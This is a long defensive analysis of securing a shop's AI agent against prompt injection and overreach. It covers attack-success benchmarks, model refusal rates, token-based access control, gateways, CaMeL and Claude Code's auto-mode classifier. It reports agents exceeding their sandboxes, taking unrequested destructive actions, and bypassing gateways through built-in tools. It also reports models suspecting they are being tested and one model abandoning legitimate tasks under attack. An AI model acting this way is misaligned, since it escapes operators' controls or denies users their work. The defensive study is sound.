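Training does not guarantee safe behaviour, so operators have to rely on measurements. Anthropic published detailed measurements in September 2026 in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, its report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Gray Swan, a security-testing firm, ran 1,804 injection attacks in 37 scenarios where an agent writes code, calls tools or operates a computer through its screen. It tried to make the agent do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or sending money. Gray Swan took the attacks from public competitions like the one Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe, selecting those that transferred well from one model to another.

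| Model | Success on 1 attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust of the other developers' models, with an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most were between 24% and 53%. Test conditions differed, as Anthropic's models ran with their standard blocking classifiers but without injection-specific safeguards, while Gray Swan reached the others through public services that may include safeguards. Most successful attacks on Fable 5.1 were in scenarios where the agent operated a screen. In the tool-calling scenarios, which are closest to the shop's agent, its rate within 15 attempts was 0.0%.

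The number of attempts matters a great deal. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

For Opus 5, with p = 0.4% and k = 15, the formula gives 5.8%, a little above the measured 4.8%. The formula overestimates the risk when some tasks resist every attack. VentureBeat reports that in one screen-operating test of the older Claude Opus 4.6, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. The formula would give almost 100% for 200 attempts.

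A fixed set of attacks is also a poor test of how a model handles an attacker who adapts. Gray Swan has a tool called Shade that refines its attacks by trial and error. The firm trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts per scenario against newer ones. The table gives results for models that reason before answering. Injection probes are classifiers that inspect tool results before the model acts on them.

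| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios broken with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 was the most robust model against the fixed attacks, but did worst of these three against the adaptive one. An operator who relied on the first table alone could therefore choose a model badly. Shade has advantages that most real attackers lack, since it practised on the same scenarios and nobody cut it off after repeated failures.

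Results from different system cards are hard to compare even for one model. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes July figures of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts. By September, Opus 5 was at 4.8% because Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the test in its report.

Tests may also become worse at predicting behaviour in use. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, are one model with two levels of safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), both more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

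### Refusals across fifteen models

Kodathala (2026), in *AIAUTHZ*, compared a wider range of models on eight scenarios from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make live agents misbehave. In each scenario, the model had dangerous tools and faced an attack designed to make it use them. Kodathala ran every scenario five times with different amounts of randomness, and counted a refusal only if the model never made the dangerous tool call.

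| Scenarios refused | Models |
|---|---|
| 100% | Fable 5 |
| 75% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM 5.2, MiMo V2.5 Pro, MiniMax M3, Sonnet 5 |
| 62% | GPT-5 mini, Kimi K2.6, Nemotron 3 Ultra |
| 50% | GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.5, Opus 4.8 |
| 38% | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash |

A fifteenth model, Qwen3 Max, refused one of the four scenarios it completed. Price did not predict safety. Opus 4.8 cost the most and refused half the scenarios, while MiniMax M3 cost about a twentieth as much and refused three quarters.

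With eight scenarios, one different result moves a score by 12.5 points, so small gaps between models mean little. Even Fable 5's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that failed 30% of such scenarios would still pass all eight about 6% of the time. The scoring rule is also strict, since one bad run in five fails the scenario. That suits Kodathala's argument for aiAuthZ, a gateway that authorises tool calls outside the model, because the worst case is the relevant one for that argument.

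Refusal rates depend on the setting as well as the model. Among four Claude models in Anthropic's September tests, Opus 5 refused the smallest share of malicious requests as a coding agent (83.6%) and the largest share when operating a computer (93.75%).

### The case for relying on training

Filters and permission checks protect only the paths where someone has installed them. If a shop employee connects the same model to a new spreadsheet tool and forgets to route it through the gateway, the model still has its trained safety behaviour. The model also processes everything that affects its answer, including retrieved tickets that never went through the check on the user's message.

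Training can also prepare a model for requests that no rule anticipated. Anthropic's testers asked Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with different safeguards, to write a scene for a novel involving a deceptive phone call about polling places. It wrote the scene but left out the script for the call, explaining that the script would work just as well outside the novel. A keyword rule would probably have blocked the whole request or none of it. The results are uneven, however. In another conversation, the model repeatedly refused to build a list of supporters with invented identities but described how someone could make one.

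In Kodathala's experiment, a separate content-safety classifier flagged only four of the eight attacks, because the attacks were unauthorised actions phrased as ordinary requests. Six of the models refused at least six of the eight attacks.

Injection success rates have also fallen sharply. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, succeeded 33.6% of the time within ten attempts. The 2026 tests use different attacks, but within the September card, Fable 5.1's rate within 15 attempts is less than a sixth of Fable 5's. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. That result should not be credited to training alone, because Anthropic notes in its September card that browser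 attacks developed against Opus 4.7 still work on more recent models without additional safeguards.

Training can also reduce overreach when there is no attacker. Anthropic's Siren evaluation gave models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to limit what a program can reach. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 misused resources outside the sandbox in 25.8% of scenarios, compared with 0.6% to 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. Yet according to Exame, Anthropic's documentation for managed agents states that the model's behaviour is not a security control and advises customers to limit network access as well.

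### What training cannot supply

Like an input filter, a model cannot verify who is speaking, because it has no key or account database to check a claim against. Better training could make it less likely to accept a user's claim to be a manager, but it would then also turn away some real managers.

Training also cannot teach a model what a particular organisation currently allows. The developer finished training before the shop set its refund limit and before an employee changed jobs. The operator can put current permissions in the prompt, but the model is not guaranteed to follow them.

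The behaviour can also change after the operator has tested it. Fine-tuning a model on the shop's past conversations changes the same weights that produce refusals, so a project to improve the model's tone can accidentally weaken its refusals. Pant and colleagues cite reports that people have removed much of the refusal behaviour from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, without retraining them.

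A developer's update can improve one safety behaviour and weaken another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test, but had the lowest refusal rate of the models compared for malicious requests in coding and computer-use tests. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator thezvi, found some decline on harmlessness measures in the November release, though most scores were still very high.

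The model that answers a request can change without an update. When Fable 5.1's classifiers block a request, Anthropic can pass it to the older Opus 4.8, which happened in 23% of runs on Gray Swan's benchmark. Attacks on the two models had similarly low success rates in that benchmark, but if an operator has tested only one, customers may still get answers from the other.

Caution can also stop a model from doing legitimate work. In a banking test with 20 pairs of user tasks and injected instructions, Kodathala found that Fable 5 resisted every attack but completed none of the users' own tasks while under attack. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the shop's service might therefore succeed even if the model resists the injected instructions.

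### The five cases at the model

**(a) Harmful content.** If moderation misses the request for a dangerous chemical, the model has a good chance of refusing it, because developers train heavily on refusing such requests. The model may also recognise the request when it is worded in a way that the filter's examples did not cover.

**(b) Hidden instructions.** Instruction ranking should handle this case, and a current model will probably ignore the text in the ticket. But an attacker can easily send many tickets. At a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, 1,000 tickets would produce about one success on average, if the attempts are independent. The model might also notice the attack and stop work, leaving the employee to deal with the ticket herself.

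Someone who has stolen a staff member's credential can use the genuine account to ask for ordinary refunds. The model has no reason to refuse these requests and no way to tell who is making them.

**(d) The wrong batch.** Here the model itself makes the mistake. Refusal training does not help, because the employee's request is legitimate. A model trained to confirm large or irreversible actions might list the dates and ask before paying, but it may not ask if its confidence in the wrong dates is high.

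**(e) The insider.** A model that refused the employee's questions would interfere with her job. It also has no record of the customers she looked up the day before, unless the application gives it a memory of earlier sessions.

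## Identity and access control

Identity and access management verifies who is making a request and looks up what that person may do, using keys, account records and rules that ordinary software enforces. Neither an input filter nor a model can do this. In guidance reported by Help Net Security, Rittenhouse and Johnson say, "The model is never the control." AWS, Rittenhouse's employer, describes the controls around an agent as a "security box" that everything passing between the agent and the outside world must go through. The box is "external to the agent, deterministic in its enforcement", although AWS expects that specialised agents might one day replace some of its fixed rules, which would make those parts probabilistic.

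### One refund, step by step

Suppose a support representative receives the complaint about the cracked $89 kettle and uses the internal console to ask the agent to refund the order.

1. The representative signs in, and the shop's identity provider issues a token, a signed piece of data that names her and soon expires.
2. The console opens a task from a template that a manager approved earlier. The refund template lets the agent read one order and refund it once, up to the price paid.
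3. The agent service exchanges the representative's token for a new one that covers only this task.
4. The agent uses the new token to fetch the order, and the order system returns only what the representative may read.
5. The model proposes a tool call with the order number and the amount.
6. A policy engine, a program that evaluates written access rules, allows or denies the call.
7. If the engine allows the call, the payment system receives exactly the request that the engine checked.

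The exchange of tokens can follow a 2020 standard, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange. The agent service sends the representative's token to a token server, which returns one with a narrower scope. The new token still identifies the representative, but a field called the "act" claim names the agent as the party now acting for her. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, a design that the network and security company Cloudflare published, also puts the task into the credential. For the kettle, it might contain:

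| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Acting for | The representative |
| Current actor | The support agent |
| Task | Refund one named order, up to $89 |
| Valid at | The order and payment systems |
| Expires | In ten minutes |
| Bound to | A key held outside the model |

SANS Institute's *AI Beyond Prompts* (2026) cites a survey in which 74% of organisations ran agents that needed their own credentials. Companies have often given automated software a service account with broad rights and a long-lived key. The key still works after the task ends and can remain in memory or log files, where an attacker may find it. AWS's *Agentic security* recommends giving agents temporary, scoped credentials instead, with a traceable chain of authorization for every action.

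Anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it, but a sender-constrained token works only with a secret key. Under a standard called DPoP, the harness (the software that runs the agent and relays its tool calls) signs a fresh proof with that key for each request. A thief who copies the token from a log cannot produce the proof, and the model never receives the key. But as Silverlock points out, the proof covers only the type of request and the address it goes to, not the request's contents. A fault could therefore change $89 to $890 after the policy check without invalidating the proof. To prevent this, the harness has to freeze the complete request, have the policy engine check it, and send that same request.

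Rittenhouse and Johnson name Cedar and Open Policy Agent as policy engines that can do this at scale. The shop's rule might allow a refund only if the user is a representative, the order number matches the task, the amount is within the limit and nobody has refunded the order. The engine denies any call that no rule allows. It doesn't read the conversation, so a persuasive message cannot influence it.

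### Combining the limits

The representative, the agent service and the task each have their own limit. The representative may refund any order up to $200, the agent service may refund any order up to $100, and this task covers one order up to $89. Silverlock's design takes the intersection when the task starts:

task's authority = user's authority ∩ agent service's authority ∩ task template

Resource owners can narrow this further with their own policies. A refund goes through only if every limit allows it.

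| Proposed refund | Representative | Agent service | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $89 on the kettle order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| $95 on the kettle order | Yes | Yes | No | Denied |
| $150 on the kettle order | Yes | No | No | Denied |
| $60 on another order | Yes | Yes | No | Denied |

Leaving out any of the three limits would cause a problem. If the agent used only its own authority, a trainee who may refund $20 could get $100 by asking the agent, making the agent a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler. If it used the representative's full authority, text hidden in a ticket could trigger refunds of up to $200 on any order. The task limit prevents that, and it takes little work to maintain because managers write one template per kind of task rather than one per request.

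The same rule should apply when an agent passes work to another agent. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined four common ways of building agents. The popular frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen had no built-in authorization. The fourth, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), is a standard for connecting agents to tools. It offered some protection, such as short-lived tokens that work at only one server, but no way to narrow authority at each handover.

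Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker that issues a narrower token at every handover and checks every tool call. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, a compromised sub-agent with an ordinary shared token could perform all 8,100 available actions, while one behind the broker could perform 1.5 on average. This difference is mostly due to the set-up, since the broker limited each sub-agent to its task and the tasks were small. Dantuluri and Sundi also work for a company that sells such a product. More generally, they found that no existing standard covers all eight of their requirements, so an operator has to combine several. The broker's protection also depends on the security of the agents' own identities, since an attacker who could present the victim agent's identity was able to use its stolen token.

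### Searching with the user's permissions

Permissions have to limit what the agent reads as well as what it does. When a customer signs in through the website, the order system could look up her orders with a parameterised query and take the customer number from her sign-in token. If the model supplied the number instead, an injected instruction could change it. A document search can similarly store a list of permitted readers with each document and remove documents the user may not read before ranking the rest. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend using the company's existing access system, whether it grants access by job role or by attributes such as department and region.

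This works well when the agent serves one person at a time. It becomes much harder when several people share an agent, which Silverlock calls the "multiplayer access control problem". Suppose the shop adds its agent to a team chat. The finance manager asks for a summary that draws on supplier prices, which representatives are not allowed to see. If a representative then asks about the same product, the agent could draw on that summary and leak the prices. The shop could keep a separate context for each person or restrict the agent to information that everyone in the chat is allowed to read, but either would make the agent less useful. Storing answers for reuse creates the same risk, because the next person to ask may have fewer access rights.

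Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that solves the whole problem, and cites *CI-Work*, a benchmark of simulated office work in which privacy violation rates ranged from 15.8% to 50.9%.

### The aiAuthZ gateway

Kodathala designed aiAuthZ to tie each tool call to a verified message from a person. The gateway runs on a separate computer for which the agent has no credentials, so a deceived agent can neither read the policy nor change it. Every user has a secret key, and the user's software adds a code to each message:

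tag = HMAC(key; user, session, hash of the message, nonce, time)

HMAC is a function whose output only someone with the key can compute. The hash is a short fingerprint of the message, and the nonce is a random number that the gateway accepts only once, so someone who captures a message cannot send it again. By default, messages expire after 300 seconds. Each tool call must refer to the latest verified message, and the gateway applies the permissions of the person who sent it. A customer who claims to own the shop still gets only a customer's permissions, because she signed the message with a customer's key.

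The gateway checks whether the user's role may use the tool, whether the arguments are acceptable and whether the user has made too many calls. The argument rules cover file locations, web addresses, message recipients and how much data the agent may write.

With the gateway in place, none of the 15 models in Kodathala's refusal experiment could complete an attack in any of the eight scenarios. The gateway took at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision. Kodathala acknowledges that a policy that forbids a tool will naturally block calls to it. The result matters because it was the same for every model, although their refusal rates had varied widely. In a separate test with longer inputs, some models obeyed a malicious instruction that they had refused in a short prompt, and the gateway blocked all 12 of the resulting calls.

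Kodathala also measured how much the identity check contributes, using nine cases from *Agents of Chaos*. The full gateway blocked the attacks in all nine, while a version that checked only the arguments blocked four. In the other five, an outsider impersonated the owner to use a tool that the owner needed. A policy that cannot tell the owner from the outsider must either allow both to use the tool or block both.

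Kodathala's banking test, in which Fable 5 completed none of the users' tasks while under attack, came from AgentDojo. In this benchmark, agents carry out everyday tasks while reading material that may contain injected instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) describes its 97 user tasks and 35 attack goals, set in a simulated office, a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel service. Kodathala ran the banking part on Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with a gateway rule that the agent could pay only known payees. The gateway blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, including payments, changes to scheduled payments and two password changes. It also blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee, and when there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% for both models.

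On this test the gateway probably wasn't worth using, because neither model had completed an attack without it. The protection came from the argument rules. The identity check couldn't stop the injected instructions because they acted through the real user's session, and the gateway correctly verified that user every time.

### Tools outside the gateway

The gateway failed when the agent could bypass it. Agent runtimes often come with their own tools for running commands, editing files and opening web pages. When Kodathala tested two runtimes with these tools left on, the model carried out the sensitive action through a built-in tool. The gateway's policy was correct but had no effect because the call never reached it. This violates complete mediation, Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that every access must be checked.

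The agent could bypass the shop's refund limits if it could also run commands on a machine that stores the payment system's password. Kodathala suggests three remedies. A program can scan the configuration and report overlapping tools. The operator can place the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. The strongest remedy is to keep all passwords and keys on the gateway, which adds them to a request only after approving it, so that a tool that bypasses the gateway can't sign in.

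Even hidden credentials can leak if the agent still writes the request that uses them. A security specialist at Sophos warns in SC Media that a compromised agent could make a general-purpose proxy send the credential to an attacker. The specialist recommends sealed tools, where a separate process writes the whole network request and the agent chooses only the tool and its parameters, but found no single project that fully provided this.

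### Authority that narrows as the agent reads

A task may need to read private data and contact outsiders, but it may not need to read the data first. Rittenhouse and Johnson advise against giving one agent access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The shop's agent has all three because it reads orders and tickets and sends email.

Silverlock's Agent Access Model uses a mechanism called the Trust Ratchet to remove permissions during a task when certain events occur, such as reading a protected record. The operator lists these events in advance. When the agent requests a protected record, the harness sends the restrictions for that event to every enforcement point and releases the record to the model only after all of them confirm that the restrictions are in place. The removed permissions cannot be restored during the same task, even with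 a person's approval. Someone has to authorise a new task, which starts under the same restrictions if it inherits the protected data.

In Silverlock's example, a finance agent compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers and posts a summary. The agent starts with permission to contact the processor's support desk, but loses it before the model sees the report, because the report counts as protected. One ledger entry contains an injected instruction to attach the account history to a support case. The agent tries to follow it, but the harness rejects the call and the network separately blocks the connection. The agent can still post its summary to the finance team, in a fixed format that allows totals and a status but no free text.

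The shop could adopt a simpler version in which the agent, once it has opened a customer's record, can send email only to the address on that record. Broad restrictions also stop legitimate work, such as a representative forwarding a damage report to the courier. Silverlock accepts this drawback and notes that data can still escape through an approved destination that an attacker controls. The article describes an architecture but gives no test results, and Cloudflare sells network services that could run it.

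### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the agent's actions. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in 2025. It builds on a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to split the agent between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how the parts work together:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the tool calls to make.
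2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the calls. It stores the results as variables, which the privileged model never sees.
3. If the task involves understanding untrusted text, a second, quarantined model reads the text and returns a value. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may read it. Before each tool call, policies use these labels to allow or deny the call.

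Suppose a representative asks the agent to email a customer a summary of her complaint. The program fetches the ticket, has the quarantined model summarise it and sends the summary to the address on the customer's account. Instructions hidden in the ticket might distort the summary, but they cannot add a second email, because the program was complete before any model read the ticket. A policy can also require the recipient's address to come from the account, not the ticket.

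*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on three parts of AgentDojo with attacks that adapt to the defence. The table shows how many ordinary tasks the agents completed when not under attack, and how many adaptive attacks succeeded.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks succeeding, no defence | Attacks succeeding, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
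| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it reduced the number of completed tasks the most for four of the five models. The PIGuard filter stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but failed to stop 28% of the adaptive ones.

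Part of CaMeL's loss in task success comes from planning in advance. The privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before anyone has seen that output, so it needs an exact description of the format and cannot change the plan if the data is unexpected. Stronger models handle this better. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial tasks, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

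The same team divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents. When each agent ran CaMeL without the optional data policies, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, though the benchmark's fixed attacks are easier to resist than adaptive ones. The remaining attacks succeeded because data that one agent treated as untrusted reached the next agent as an instruction. An extended version that keeps instructions and data separate between agents reduced successful attacks to zero but lowered task success on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points.

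CaMeL's separation does not protect against false information. An attacker who cannot add a payment may still be able to change the account number that the quarantined model reads from an invoice. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), attacks of this kind succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence, 25.0% with CaMeL's two models alone and 23.1% with its normal policies. A strict mode, which also tracks indirect influence such as untrusted data determining which branch of the program runs, stopped them all. According to the paper, however, complete policies are much harder to write for real systems than for a benchmark.

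Some tasks undermine the separation. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL without policy checks, and two attacks succeeded on a task that asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, which gave the file control over the agent's actions. With policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. SC Media reported in August 2026 that no mainstream agent product had adopted CaMeL, and these drawbacks may help explain why.

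### Who writes the permissions

The permissions people set for each task are often too broad in practice. The SANS Institute observes that agents often have the same standing privileges as the people they assist. Silverlock suggests that the staff who write policies may grant extra access to avoid support requests. The Agent Access Model uses its activity records to find permissions that successful runs never needed, and proposes removing them from future tasks. A person still decides, because an unused permission might be needed in a rare emergency, and repeated denials might come from an attacker trying to make a forbidden action look routine.

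Software can also derive permissions from each request. Progent, for example, has a language model read the user's request and write a list of allowed tools and arguments, which ordinary software then enforces. In Ma and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, Progent lowered the share of tasks completed by 3.5 to 10.6 percentage points, a much smaller drop than CaMeL's, and adaptive attacks succeeded at most 7.7% of the time. It did much worse on AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, where the share of tasks GPT-4o-mini completed fell from 46.7% to 6.7%.

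Such a system enforces its rules deterministically, but a model writes those rules based on the text it reads. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when software replaces earlier messages with a summary because a conversation has exceeded the model's length limit. Permissions derived from these summaries allowed payment to an attacker's account in up to 91% of cases, while permissions derived from the user's own words never did. The researchers propose authenticating each user message when it arrives and showing only those messages to the model that writes the permissions. With this change, all 40 attempted attacks failed. Writing the permissions only once, at the start, would also prevent later text from affecting them, but agents then completed a second task in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 when each request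 got its own permissions.

Fei and colleagues also prove a limit on any permission system that sees text without knowing who wrote it. Let g be the chance that it accepts a value from a genuine document, and f the chance that it accepts one from a forgery. Then

g − f ≤ TV

where TV is the total variation distance between what the system reads in the two cases. If the forgery is a perfect imitation, TV is 0 and the system must accept both equally often. A better model would not help, but checking the document's source would. The shop could, for example, take bank details only from its own supplier records and never from an invoice.

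### Harm within the rules

A correct permission check can still approve a harmful action, such as a refund for a kettle that was never broken. Kodathala says aiAuthZ cannot prevent such actions, or destructive decisions by owners who are entitled to make them.

Permitted actions can also add up to harm. Fifty refunds of $89, each issued in its own task, would all pass the check but cost the shop $4,450. A daily limit on total refunds per employee would catch this, but only if the shop anticipates the problem and sets one. The Trust Ratchet tracks what the agent has read within one task, so it would not detect a pattern across tasks.

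An injected instruction can also succeed if it calls for an action the user is allowed to take, because the agent acts with the user's real identity and permissions. If a representative is allowed to email any customer, authorization alone will not stop her agent from following a hidden instruction to send one of them an insulting message in her name. Giving the agent narrower tasks reduces the opportunities for such attacks but cannot remove them while the agent still has useful work to do.

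### The five cases at the permission check

**(a) Harmful content.** The agent can answer the question about a dangerous chemical without calling a tool, so the permission check never runs. Signing in lets the shop identify the account that asked, but it doesn't stop the agent from answering.

**(b) Hidden instructions.** Access control protects well against hidden instructions if the agent's access is limited to a narrow task. An agent limited to one ticket can't read other customers' records, and an email rule can restrict it to the address on the account. If the agent has all the employee's rights and can email any address, the attack can succeed, because the employee is allowed to read those records.

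**(c)** If a thief uses an employee's stolen credential, the system treats the thief as the employee and approves the requests. A sender-constrained token helps if the thief copied only the token, but not if the thief has the employee's password and can complete the sign-in. The agent's limit still caps each refund at $100.

**(d) The wrong batch.** If the console takes the list of orders from the courier's records before the task starts, the policy engine will deny refunds on any other order. If the agent picks the dates itself, every refund looks valid to the policy engine, and only a cap on the number or total value of refunds would limit the damage.

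**(e) The insider.** The employee is allowed to look up customers, so each of her questions passes the access check. The shop could restrict her to customers whose tickets she is handling and limit her daily look-ups. Both rules would slow her down, but she could still copy the records she sees in her work.

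## Checking proposed actions by their meaning

A permission check can confirm that a representative's agent may email customers, but not that the representative asked for this particular email. Before the call takes effect, an action check tests whether it fits what the user asked for and what the organisation allows.

An operator cannot simply reuse an input filter to check proposed actions, because a tool call consists of a function name and arguments and looks little like a chat message. *Parallax* (2026), a design for securing agents, includes a test with 50 legitimate actions, such as installing software and sending email. In the strictest setting, the system blocked 18 of them. A classifier trained on the text of prompt injections caused 14 of these mistakes, each with 100% confidence.

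### Google's semantic governance engine

Google Cloud offers an action check called semantic governance. Administrators write rules in plain English, and a language model applies them to each tool call:

1. The agent's model returns a response that contains a proposed tool call.
2. A gateway between the agent and the model intercepts the response and uses the agent's identity to look up the rules for that agent.
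3. The gateway sends the call to the policy engine. The engine also takes into account the user's prompt, the earlier conversation, the rules and the descriptions of the available tools.
4. The engine's language model checks the call against the user's intent and against the rules.
5. If both checks pass, the verdict is "allow" and the call proceeds. Otherwise the engine removes the call from the response and gives a reason, which the agent can pass on to the user.

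The user-intent check is on by default. If a user asks for a calendar summary and the model proposes sending an email, the engine denies the call even if the agent has permission to send email. Google calls the plain-language rules "constraints". One of its examples forbids automatic refunds above $75, so the engine would stop an agent from refunding an $89 order.

Google states that semantic governance complements access control and does not override or replace it, so operators still need IAM, rate limits and network security. The sample settings in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* make the gateway fail closed when the engine is unavailable.

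The engine applies each constraint as written, without translating it into a formal policy language, so the wording matters. Google Cloud advises administrators to state exact limits and use the names of the tool's own parameters. Its example of a constraint that fails is "Keep the duration to a reasonable amount of time." But ordinary software could enforce an exact limit on a named parameter without error. The shop should therefore put its refund cap in the deterministic policy engine and use the language model only for rules that depend on meaning, such as refunding damaged goods but not purchases the customer regrets.

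In another, more worrying example from Google, a constraint forbids starting a marketing campaign without a manager's approval. The engine blocks the campaign at first, then allows it after the user types that a named vice president has approved the budget. The only evidence of approval is the user's own statement, though Google presents it as documented approval. The shop should record approvals in a system that verifies the manager's identity, and have the policy engine look for the record there.

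### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user to approve each command and file change by default. Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, hands most of these approvals to an automatic check. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is now the built-in starting mode on every plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the first version, which handled a proposed action in this order:

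1. Permission rules come first. Auto mode allows tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, and actions that the user has specifically permitted. It sets aside any user rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code.
2. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review and undo them later.
3. Everything else goes to a fast filter, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. The filter is a language model that answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
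4. If the filter flags an action, the same model examines it again and reasons step by step before deciding.

The session continues after a blocked action. The agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the system stops and prompts the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the results of its tools. Anthropic withholds the prose because an agent might justify a bad action persuasively, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed to it. It withholds tool results because injected instructions usually arrive in them. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to an outside address and the agent tries to follow it, the classifier can detect that the user did not ask for the transfer, even though it never receives the file.

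The classifier does not see tool results, so if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the job's number in a query result or invented it. In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's prose and tool results made the classifier worse at catching overreach. Withholding the user's messages as well as the prose and tool results left the fewest dangerous actions undetected, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

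Anthropic published these error rates for the March version:

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning stage | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage examines only the actions the filter has flagged, so it can remove false alarms but cannot catch anything the filter missed. It cut the number of harmless calls blocked from about 850 to 40, but also allowed some dangerous actions that the filter had stopped.

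The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic took the cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude any overreach that nobody noticed.

### The scope of consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. In one example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent tried to overwrite the change's history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that as permission for the new one.

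The same thing could happen at the shop. A representative types "sort this customer out", and the agent proposes refunds on three orders. The refunds concern the right customer and might well satisfy her, but the representative has not agreed to them. To judge the call correctly, the classifier has to decide how far a vague instruction extends. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Anthropic tried to reduce the misses further by rewording the instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

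*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats the problem as one of authorization, because users rarely list what is off limits and the agent has to infer it. Removing the statement of consent from otherwise matching scenarios raised Claude Code's rate of overreach from 0.0% to 17.1%. Clear instructions can therefore prevent many of the cases that are hardest for a classifier. The shop's task templates name one order and one maximum amount, so the instructions are clear regardless of the representative's phrasing.

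*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but its limits were not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far. Over a third of the actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because the agents made them by editing project files, which auto mode allows without a check. Of the 160 actions that did reach it, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

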